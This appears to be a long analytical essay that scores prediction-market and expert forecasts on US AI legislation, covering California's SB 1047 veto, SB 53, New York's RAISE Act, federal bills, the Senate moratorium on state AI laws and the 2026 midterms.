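Newsom raised two main objections in his veto message. He argued that covering only the most expensive models could create a false sense of security, since smaller, more specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough.

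Most forecasters who commented doubted that Newsom's first objection was sincere. Mowshowitz thought a more comprehensive bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He pointed out that Newsom was complaining that the bill left out small companies after recently worrying about its effect on them. Mowshowitz suggested that concern for the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions were other possible explanations for the veto. The journalist Kelsey Piper attributed it to lobbyists. Mowshowitz found only one person, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought at least some of Newsom's words were sincere.

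Traders on Manifold's main market had a more careful discussion. JBar thought Newsom was trying to please both camps, giving opponents the veto and supporters some strong language about risk. William Kiely replied that Newsom was calling for weaker rules in his veto message, because he wanted to exempt low-risk uses. They eventually agreed that Newsom wanted rules to cover more sizes of model but fewer kinds of use.

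On that reading, the veto message is at least consistent, since a governor could sincerely prefer to regulate what people do with AI, whatever the size of the model. Mowshowitz argued that such rules would fail against catastrophic risks, because once a dangerous model is available, people will use it in forbidden ways, and only its developer could have prevented that. This is a strong argument against Newsom's policy, but it doesn't show that he was lying about it. Mowshowitz and Astral Codex Ten, which was just as scathing, were both reacting to the defeat of a bill they had supported.

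Newsom's motive matters for scoring because a forecast can be right for the wrong reason. Nanda expected a veto because of Pelosi, the technology companies and Newsom's ambitions, but a governor who honestly feared for California's AI industry would also have vetoed the bill. The Brier score is 0.04 in both cases, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts for the next bill. If industry pressure caused the veto, a new bill would need to divide or satisfy the companies. If Newsom objected to the bill's design, a redesigned bill could win him over despite their opposition.

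Newsom left room for a second attempt, writing that California might well need to act alone if Congress did not. He named three academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to help develop new guardrails. Mowshowitz took this as a clear sign that regulation was coming in some form. A more cynical trader on Manifold predicted that "the people with real power" would again get the veto they wanted on the next bill. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a related bill by Wiener, as Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discuss in *Scaling Laws*.

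## State frontier-model laws after the veto: SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. Forecasters had to decide how much weight to give the 2024 veto when predicting what would happen to these two bills.

### How the veto led to SB 53

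After the veto, Newsom asked a working group how California should regulate frontier models. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended that developers disclose how they assess and manage risks, and that the state collect incident reports. They compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that the group mostly endorsed policies Newsom had just vetoed, although the group barely discussed legal liability.

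SB 53 follows much of this advice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes it as much narrower than SB 1047. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

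SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models, and it has neither SB 1047's duty of reasonable care nor its yearly outside audits. Legislators also weakened the bill before the final votes. They removed outside audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The votes would not have helped a forecaster much. SB 53's final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and the vetoed SB 1047 had passed the Senate by a similar 29 to 9. The better evidence was that SB 53 required less of companies, drew on a report Newsom had commissioned and had Anthropic's endorsement, though Meta and OpenAI still opposed it, according to Government Technology.

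When Newsom vetoed the earlier bill in 2024, he objected that a law limited to the largest models could create a false sense of security, but he then signed SB 53, which has the same limit. SB 53 partly addresses his concern by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the objection still can't have been decisive. His signature doesn't show whether strict duties or industry pressure mattered more in 2024, because SB 53 reduced both.

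### Dean Ball's forecast

In early September, before the full Assembly voted, Dean Ball told Transformer "with roughly 75% confidence" that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month. Ball had been a prominent critic of SB 1047 and had recently left his job as a White House AI adviser. His forecast has a signed error of −0.25 and a Brier score of 0.06.

Ball's deadline made the forecast harder than it looks. It combined three uncertainties:

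P(law by 30 September) = P(legislature passes it) × P(Newsom signs it) × P(he signs before October)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 88% gives 75%. Ball must have thought the chance of an eventual signature was at least 75%, and probably thought it was higher.

Newsom had until 12 October to decide, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, and he signed one day before Ball's deadline. If he had signed two days later, Ball would have scored 0.56 despite being right about the bill. The forecast is still useful evidence because Ball made it more than three weeks ahead. By the last week, Newsom had hinted at his support.

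### The California market

No prediction market seems to have covered whether SB 53 would become law. Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* opened only after Newsom had signed the bill.

The closest substitute is Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* Archived copies of the page show a price of 51% on 31 January 2025, with ten traders, and 47% on 8 June. The price was 52% by mid-August, and the question resolved Yes on 4 October. The January price has a signed error of −0.49 and a Brier score of 0.24.

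How bad that is depends on which part of the rules one applies. The first sentence counts any new state law "specifically focused on AI safety or AI regulation". California enacted 18 AI-related laws in 2024, according to CSET, so under this wording the chance of a Yes was close to 100%. Steptoe lists a law on companion chatbots, signed by Newsom on 13 October 2025, that could have met this wording even if he had vetoed SB 53.

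But a list further down requires the bill to focus primarily on AI safety, with AI labs, computing power and model evaluations as examples. Under that wording, SB 53 was by far the most likely way for the question to resolve Yes, and 51% was quite a sensible forecast in January. It was close to the 57% that the 2024 base rates gave for a typical AI bill.

The August price is harder to justify. Since January, the working group had published its report and the Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, yet the price had risen by just one point. Only three more traders had joined, so the most likely explanation is that hardly anyone was paying attention. A few weeks later, Ball gave a higher probability to an outcome with a much earlier deadline. Legislators had weakened the bill in the meantime, which explains some of the difference.

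Traders on a related Manifold market made the opposite error on a stricter measure. In both January and June, they gave a 21% chance that the United States or California would require licenses to train large models before 2026. Neither did, so both forecasts had a signed error of +0.21 and a Brier score of 0.04.

### What New York enacted

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, told Tech Brew (2025) that he published a first version in March 2025 and amended it in May and June. The legislature passed it in June. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explains that the bill required large developers to adopt a safety protocol and review it every year. It also barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that SB 53 does not include.

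Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it afterwards. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

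Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the amended RAISE Act a substantial overhaul that closely tracks SB 53, with a few important differences. The figures below for the original bill come from Greenberg Traurig (2025), and those for the amended law come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Davis Polk.

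| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $100 million in training costs | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Adopt a safety protocol and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
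| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### Forecasts of the RAISE Act

The oldest market, like California's, was loosely worded. Manifold's *Will there be a NY State AI Safety bill in 2025?* would resolve Yes if any bill "on AI safety or AI regulation", such as the RAISE Act, became law in New York that year. It stood at 25% at the end of January 2025 and 24% in early June. Hochul signed the act in December, which satisfied the rules, so the January probability has a signed error of −0.75 and a Brier score of 0.56.

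That is the worst score for either state, but 25% was defensible because Bores had not yet published the bill and most state AI bills fail. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that about 9% of the bills it tracked in 2025 became law, and most of those were on government use of AI or state investment. The June price is odder because Steptoe's list of AI laws affecting developers includes a New York budget bill from 9 May, so a lenient reader could have argued the answer was already Yes.

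After the legislature passed the RAISE Act, one trader cited votes of 119 to 22 and 58 to 1 and argued that the chance of a signature was above 50%, "definitely above 36". By mid-August the market was at 63%. Two markets on the RAISE Act itself were at similar levels that month. One, Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?*, was at 59% with six traders then and 60% with seven at the end of October.

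Newsom had signed SB 53 between those two dates. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, had predicted that his signature would make it politically easier for Hochul to sign the RAISE Act. The price didn't indicate that traders agreed.

The forecasts got worse in December as the decision approached, and the same market fell to 49% by the middle of the month. One trader, who admitted to not knowing the details, had been lowering prices in quiet markets because the year was ending. Another replied that Hochul would probably decide around Christmas, and bought Yes.

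Lowering a price as the deadline approaches makes sense if the event is equally likely on any remaining day. On that assumption, a price of 60% with 62 days left should fall to 1 − 0.4^(16/62), or about 21%, with 16 days left. But if a governor is likely to decide just before the deadline, weeks without a decision provide almost no information, and the price should have stayed near 60%.

A larger market, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, fell further. In archived copies of the page, traders gave the bill a 70% chance of becoming law on 6 December and 43% on 16 December. Between those dates, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and the market's creator announced that the market would resolve to "Not approved by the legislature" if a near-copy of SB 53 replaced the bill.

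The new rule probably did not cause much of the fall. Traders who feared a near-copy should have bought "Not approved by the legislature", but that answer stood at 0.9%. Traders overall put 57% on the legislature approving a bill that did not become law, which mostly meant a veto. Unless many traders misread the rule, they had become less confident that Hochul would sign the bill, which she did three days later.

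The creator then wasn't sure whether the signed bill was still the RAISE Act. He sold his own position, a bet against the bill, so that he would have no stake in the ruling. He asked two AI models, Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, to compare the texts, and planned to poll his colleagues if the models disagreed. Both answered that the bill had become law, and he resolved the market that way on 9 January 2026. By Cooley's account, Hochul signed the original text in December and the replacement came in March, which is a simpler argument for the same answer.

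| Forecast | By | Probability | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AI safety bill in 2025 (10 traders) | 31 January 2025 | 51% | −0.49 | 0.240 |
| The same (13 traders) | 16 August 2025 | 52% | −0.48 | 0.230 |
| SB 53 signed by the end of September (Ball) | Early September 2025 | 75% | −0.25 | 0.063 |
| New York AI safety bill in 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 25% | −0.75 | 0.563 |
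| The same (18 traders) | 16 August 2025 | 63% | −0.37 | 0.137 |
| RAISE Act signed by 31 December (7 traders) | 30 October 2025 | 60% | −0.40 | 0.160 |
| The same (19 traders) | 15 December 2025 | 49% | −0.51 | 0.260 |
| RAISE Act is law on 1 January 2026 (26 traders) | 6 December 2025 | 70% | −0.30 | 0.090 |
| The same (32 traders) | 16 December 2025 | 43% | −0.57 | 0.325 |

### Whether the veto misled forecasters

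Every error in the table is negative, which means forecasters underestimated both bills' chances. The veto of SB 1047 may be why, though this is unproven. One trader advertised a RAISE Act market by calling the bill "like SB 1047 but in New York", but was buying Yes. When the bill passed in June, MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) warned that it might take a long time to be signed.

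The prices are weak evidence that the veto misled traders. California's January price was close to what one would expect from base rates alone, and inattention explains the August price at least as well as memories of the veto do. In New York, traders were right to doubt that Hochul would accept the bill as written, but they may have wrongly assumed that she faced the same choice as Newsom. Newsom could only accept or reject SB 1047, while Hochul could sign the bill and have the law rewritten.

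Two laws are too few to show whether forecasters were too doubtful. If the two decisions were independent and the August prices of 52% and 63% were exactly right, both governors would have signed 33% of the time. If forecasters were much too doubtful and the true chance was 85% for each bill, both would have signed 72% of the time, only about 2.2 times as often. The actual evidence is weaker still, because Newsom's signature made Hochul's easier.

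The scores also don't reflect how strong each law was. California's law doesn't require outside audits or impose a duty of reasonable care, and Hochul signed New York's only after lawmakers agreed to change it. A forecaster who concluded from the veto that governors would reject duties as strict as SB 1047's was largely right about 2025, but would have lost points by betting against either bill.

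## Federal AI legislation in Congress

By the end of 2025, California and New York had laws on frontier models, but Congress had passed nothing comparable. As of January 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent. Scores for forecasts about federal legislation depend heavily on whether each question's rules counted that Act.

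### Expectations in 2023 and 2024

The clearest early forecast is a wager. On 11 August 2023, after a long run of congressional hearings on AI, Samuel Hammond announced a public bet in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023). Hammond would win $400 if "major AI regulation" became law by 10 January 2025 and lose $800 if it didn't. If p is the probability of such a law, the bet breaks even when

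400p = 800(1 − p)

which gives p = 2/3. Someone interested only in the expected winnings would therefore need to believe that a law was at least 67% likely.

Hammond may have put the probability lower than that, since according to the same post it "may not be high in absolute terms". A policy analyst may also accept some expected loss on a bet of a few hundred dollars because the bet publicizes an argument.

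Hammond argued that base rates mislead people about Congress. He accepted that Congress usually does nothing, that it had a backlog of other bills and that election years tend to slow it. But he thought it worked in long quiet periods broken by bursts of activity, citing the $2.2 trillion CARES Act, which Congress passed two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. He expected AI to produce a similar shock within 12 to 18 months. He also noted that AI provisions could become law inside the annual defense bill, as had happened at the start of 2021.

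The terms of the bet were generous to Hammond, since any one of the 20 kinds of provision listed in Manifold's *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill* would have been enough. They include a requirement that AI systems imitating people disclose that they are AI, a ban on voice cloning, and standards for testing AI where human safety is at risk. Congress still passed no major AI law by the deadline, so a 67% forecast has a signed error of +0.67 and a Brier score of 0.44. Much of that error concerns when the shock would happen, so Hammond could still be right that Congress would act quickly in an AI crisis.

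By September 2024, traders on Manifold gave the same outcome an 8% chance, and a later copy of the page shows 3%. The September page also shows a 13% chance of a new federal agency to regulate AI by the end of 2024, which didn't happen either.

The same page helps show that by September 2024, before the presidential election, traders had already put a 43% chance on a US ban on publishing dangerous models by the end of 2025. An executive order would have been enough for the market to resolve Yes, so some of the 43% may have reflected hopes that a President Harris would issue one. According to Manifold, the market had 35 traders and resolved No on 1 January 2026.

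In spring 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* was based on the letter's demand and had a deadline of 1 January 2025. To count, a law, executive order or agency rule had to define a large training run and restrict such runs, for instance through permits. One of the 80 traders put the chance at 15 to 20% in an undated comment. The market resolved No. Biden's executive order had defined a threshold for large training runs but only required companies to report them.

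### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act was scored

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes (realistic fakes, often made with AI). Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's spring 2025 question, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, had a deadline of 1 January 2026. The crowd forecast was 4% on 1 May, according to the change shown on a forecaster's page, and 1% by 6 June. The final forecast was also 1%, and the question resolved No.

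That result isn't obvious from the criteria. A qualifying law had to meet three conditions:

- It had to mention AI explicitly. The Act does, as one of the ways in which someone might create an image.
- It had to create binding requirements, such as prohibited uses of a technology or an enforceable compliance mechanism. The Act creates a crime and a removal duty, so it arguably passes here too.
- It had to go beyond general technology regulation and target AI's capabilities, processes or risks. This is where the Act is weakest, because it also covers real photographs and places no duty on anyone who builds an AI model.

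RAND had ruled out the Act by name in the question's background text, explaining that the bill addressed the publication of AI-generated content, not AI systems or their development. Forecasters therefore knew that the Act wouldn't count, even though it targeted deepfakes, which are arguably an AI risk, and both chambers had already passed it.

A 4% forecast scored 0.002, but it would have scored 0.92 if RAND had counted the Act. Rescoring the crowd that way would be wrong, because forecasters would have given a probability close to 100% if the rules had included a bill that needed only the signature of a president willing to sign it.

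Traders on Kalshi, a US exchange for real-money contracts on events, had less guidance. In early May 2025, Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* offered Yes at about 45 cents, while RAND's crowd forecast was near 4%. The rules summary referred loosely to a bill "regulating AI", but the binding terms, in Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, covered only certain restrictions on products that use large language models, such as limits on training or bans on particular uses.

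Uncertainty about the Act could account for most of the gap. Let q be the chance that Kalshi would count the Act and r the chance of some other qualifying law. If Trump was certain to sign, the price should be

q + (1 − q)r

With RAND's 4% for r, a price of 45 cents implies that q was about 43%. This estimate is rough because 45 cents was the price to buy Yes, and the fair price may have been lower.

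Kalshi ruled that the Act didn't count. According to a note on Robinhood's sales page for the contract, *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, the Act restricts publishing forgeries, not creating, training, using or exporting language models. A ban on using language models to create the same images would have counted. Quiver reported a price of 6% in late November, and the price was 1% in December. The May price has a signed error of +0.45 when scored against the ruling, but much of that error may come from misjudging Kalshi's rules rather than Congress.

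Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* lists possible laws, with a deadline of 3 January 2027. In April 2025, traders put one of them, "restrictions on pornographic deepfakes", at 75%. Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which restricts such deepfakes, in May, and that should have been enough for the option to resolve Yes. In October it was still unresolved, and its probability had fallen to 45%.

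Either the 20 or so traders doubted that the creator would accept the Act, or few of them were paying attention. On a natural reading of the rules, the April forecast was good, with a signed error of −0.25, and was the only one of these forecasts that underestimated Congress. The same traders gave limits on large models a 13% chance in both months, down from 26% in an older copy.

### The scores and the base rate

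Metaculus asked whether the United States would pass a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026. The forecast was 5% in the summer of 2025, according to a list on Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), and 1% in early November. The question had 126 forecasters both times, so the drop probably came from people revising old forecasts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was already law by the time of the summer forecast, so these forecasters evidently didn't think it counted.

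On Polymarket, 499 traders bet on whether the US would enact an AI safety bill in 2025. The last trades listed in Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025* were at 0.1%, and Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* lists the outcome as No. The table leaves out these closing prices.

| Question | Forecast | When | Outcome | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI law by 10 January 2025 (Hammond's bet) | 67% | August 2023 | No | +0.67 | 0.444 |
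| The same (Manifold) | 8% | By September 2024 | No | +0.08 | 0.006 |
| New federal AI agency by the end of 2024 | 13% | By September 2024 | No | +0.13 | 0.017 |
| Ban on publishing dangerous models by the end of 2025 | 43% | By September 2024 | No | +0.43 | 0.185 |
| Law substantively regulating AI before 2026 (RAND) | 4% | 1 May 2025 | No | +0.04 | 0.002 |
| Law regulating AI in 2025 (Kalshi) | 45% | Early May 2025 | No | +0.45 | 0.203 |
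| Federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 (Metaculus) | 5% | Summer 2025 | No | +0.05 | 0.003 |

The low forecasts score extremely well, but a forecaster who knew only that Congress passes few bills would have scored well too. Of the more than 50 AI bills in Steptoe's January 2026 tracker, one had become law. That rate, under 2%, is similar to the share of all bills that Congress usually enacts. None of the 16 bills that Steptoe groups as restrictions on developers had moved beyond introduction. The bills that had passed the House were milder, such as one requiring AI training for small businesses.

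The rate depends on which bills Steptoe chose to include, and it isn't final because those bills can still pass until January 2027. Counting bills also misses text that becomes law as part of a larger bill, as Hammond pointed out about the defense act.

A more basic problem with using 2% as the forecast is that the RAND and Metaculus questions would have resolved Yes if any suitable bill had passed. If 16 bills each had an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%. But the bills weren't independent, since the same few leaders decide what reaches a vote. Rushdi and Akengin, who studied AI bills in Congress from 2018 to 2025, describe bills stalling in subcommittees and note that leaders can kill a bill by not acting on it. If all 16 depended on a single decision by the leadership, the chance that any would pass would be near 2%.

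Counting years instead of bills avoids this. Suppose Congress passed no qualifying law in the seven years from 2018 to 2024. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for events that have not happened yet, gives a (0 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 11%, chance of one passing in the next year. For the eight months after 1 May 2025, the chance is about 8%.

RAND's crowd was at 4%, more pessimistic than this simple estimate, which was reasonable given that Congress and the president mostly opposed new AI rules. But the result hardly supports one figure over the other, because a No is only 1.04 times as likely (0.96/0.92) if the true chance was 4% as if it was 8%. The crowd did read the question's criteria correctly, a modest skill that apparently not all forecasters have. Telling whether it knew anything else about Congress would take dozens of similar questions, including a few that resolved Yes.

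### The 2026 question

For 2026, Metaculus and the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) asked whether the United States would enact an AI safety statute or executive order. The measure must impose a new duty on private developers or deployers, such as safety evaluations or incident reports. That duty must depend on a model's general capability and not on a particular application, audience or type of content, so a law like the TAKE IT DOWN Act wouldn't count. An executive order could count without a vote in Congress.

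A Manifold market that copied the question stood at 37% in January 2026, but it had only three traders. A separate Manifold market, with 34 traders, stood at 26% in May, so the two figures don't show a fall. The second market had risen by about 12 points, to 31%, after a report on 6 May that the White House was studying an order to vet new models before release.

One trader, apparently an automated account, went from 12% to 45% in response to that report and a Senate committee's approval of the GUARD Act. The report was relevant, but the GUARD Act wasn't, because its age checks and disclosures apply to chatbots as an application of AI, which the criteria exclude.

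The order Trump issued in June set up a voluntary process instead. By July, the 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance at 21%, and the page lists the "watered down" order as a reason for a lower probability.

Polymarket traders gave a similar probability, 28% in May, on *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, but the Polymarket and Metaculus questions have different criteria. Polymarket excludes executive orders and counts any law that bars AI from certain applications, so a chatbot law could resolve its question Yes while the Metaculus question resolves No.

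Congress did little in the following months. On 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only enacted law. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but saw no quick path to doing so. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only plausible action before the elections was a fairly toothless measure on electricity costs.

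Less than four weeks remain before the 31 December deadline. If no statute or order qualifies by then, Metaculus's July forecast will have a signed error of +0.21 and a Brier score of 0.044, and Manifold's May price will have a signed error of +0.26 and a Brier score of 0.068. Whether the administration's restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models qualifies could be disputed, since access controls are among the duties that count. But the restriction would have to rest on a new law or executive order, not on powers that officials already had.

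### After the midterms

Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won the House and Senate on 3 November 2026, giving Trump an opposition Congress for the last two years of his term. The new majorities take over in January 2027, too late to affect any forecasting question that ends in 2026.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong AI legislation "much more likely" after the midterms. The counts that morning pointed to as many as 56 Democratic senators and 261 representatives. Even that many senators would be four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate in the Senate. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, stressed that Trump keeps the veto. Overriding it takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require at least 11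 more senators and 29 more representatives.

The election should therefore raise the probability of a federal law by less than it raises the probability that Congress passes a bill. As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of passage doubles from 20% to 40%, but the bills become less acceptable to Trump and the chance of a signature falls from 70% to 40%. The chance of a law then rises only from 14% to 16%. A forecaster who adjusts only for passage will overestimate the effect of the election.

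A compromise is possible. In June, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft framework that would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. If such a law passed, a question on federal regulation could resolve Yes even if companies ended up with fewer duties overall. On 1 December, Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver rules.

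Oversight is likely to change sooner than the law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) tells companies to expect more congressional oversight and to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) also expects a shift from deregulation to oversight. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's approval, but these alone would not make a forecasting question about statutes resolve Yes.

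## The attempt to block state AI laws

The Congress that passed almost no rules for AI developers also came close to stopping states from enforcing theirs. Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. A preemption law would have removed constraints on AI companies, so the sign of the error is reversed on these questions, as it is for the repeal of Biden's order. A negative error means that forecasters expected too little constraint.

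### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed its budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws intact, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). PolitiFact explained that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems, except laws that made AI easier to adopt. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* points out that Congress had never really blocked state laws like this without offering federal rules to replace them.

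Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation, instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Byrd rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule. The moratorium could therefore fail under the Byrd rule or in a vote.

Most experts expected the moratorium to fail on procedure. The Institute for Law & AI considered the House text clearly incompatible with the rules. In early June, Senate Republicans rewrote the provision as a condition on federal broadband money to make it look more like a budget measure. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Transformer in *The moratorium fight continues* that the parliamentarian would probably still reject it, though the case was no longer a "slam dunk". Vice President JD Vance said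 he didn't think the moratorium would be in the final bill, according to IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium*, and Republican Senator John Cornyn also expected it to be removed.

The parliamentarian then allowed the provision. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025) reported on 22 June that it would not need 60 votes. Jason Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide and was now lobbying against the moratorium, told Obsolete that the ruling shocked him. Weil had been wrong about the procedure. Vance and Cornyn were right about the result, but they had spoken before the ruling and may have expected the parliamentarian to block the provision.

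### Scoring the moratorium questions

Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) opened on 6 June, when the outcome was still in serious doubt. Its criteria for Yes were broad. A moratorium of any length would count, as would one tied to federal funds, and only the Senate had to pass it. The crowd's last forecast was 3%, for a reversed signed error of −0.03 and a Brier score of 0.0009. It had not changed for a month, so it almost certainly dates from after the Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July. It mostly reflects how likely the crowd thought Republicans were to try again in a second budget bill before the end of the year.

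Metaculus opened its question on 30 June, the day before the vote, and asked whether a moratorium of at least five years would become law in the same bill. Forecasters therefore had less than a day to predict the result before the vote. Nineteen people made forecasts, and the crowd's forecast was 0.1% in September. The site's official snapshot for scoring was set for 4 July, three days after the vote.

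A probability given in June would also need an exact date. Suppose that on 20 June somebody gave the moratorium a 25% chance of getting past the parliamentarian and, if it did, a 50% chance of surviving the Senate vote. Their combined forecast would be 12.5%. Two days later, after the parliamentarian had allowed the moratorium, it should be 50%, even though they had learned nothing about how senators would vote.

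Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) drew 61 traders and resolved No. One trader argued that bypassing the Byrd rule would effectively require the Senate to end the filibuster, the tactic that makes 60 votes necessary, and complained that people buying Yes did not appreciate this. Another thought it more likely, though still unlikely, that Republicans would win over enough Democrats. Both assumed that the parliamentarian would rule against the provision. They were right to doubt that it would become law, but the obstacle they described disappeared in late June.

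The price on Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), which had 100 traders, is even harder to interpret. As senators weakened the text, the market's creator repeatedly explained what would count, and settled on any penalty severe enough to amount to a ban. On 27 June the creator said that a penalty of $500 million per state would not be enough, but $40 billion per state might be. The entire federal broadband program was worth $42.5 billion across all states. The market might still have resolved No if the Senate had passed its version, so a trader who expected the moratorium to pass could sensibly have bet No. The market stood at 1% after the vote.

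### Did anyone expect 99 to 1?

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, during 27 hours of voting on amendments. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

Nobody seems to have publicly predicted that margin. In the last days of June, opponents were counting on every Democrat and looking for four Republicans to reach 51 votes. Three Republican senators had reportedly signed a letter against the moratorium, and two more had expressed concerns. If all five had voted to remove it, the result would have been 52 to 48. Opponents also feared that Majority Leader John Thune would restore the moratorium in a final package of amendments and pass it on party lines.

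On Sunday 29 June, Republican senators Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, and Marsha Blackburn, one of its critics, agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws, such as those protecting children online. The deal collapsed within about a day. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, describes momentum behind it until Blackburn withdrew. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, reports that she then joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike the provision.

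Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, explains why a close fight ended in a lopsided vote. The one senator who voted to keep the moratorium, Thom Tillis, was voting against every amendment on principle. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Neil Chilson, a prominent supporter of the moratorium, said the vote was a way to save face and not a real vote, and Mowshowitz saw no reason to doubt him. Once the leaders knew they would lose, senators had little to gain from going on record in support of the moratorium.

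The margin is therefore little evidence of how likely the moratorium was to pass a few days earlier. The vote could have been 99 to 1 whether 52 senators privately opposed it or 80 did. A forum post, *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*, suggests that the five-year version might have passed narrowly if events had gone a little differently. Giving it a 30 or 40% chance on the Sunday of the deal would not have been foolish, even though that forecast would have lost points.

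### The executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. On 17 November 2025 the press reported that House Republican leaders might add preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump endorsed the idea the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). The Institute for Law & AI judged this attempt unlikely to succeed, and it failed. Trump could also act by executive order, and MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* reported that he was about to sign one on the subject.

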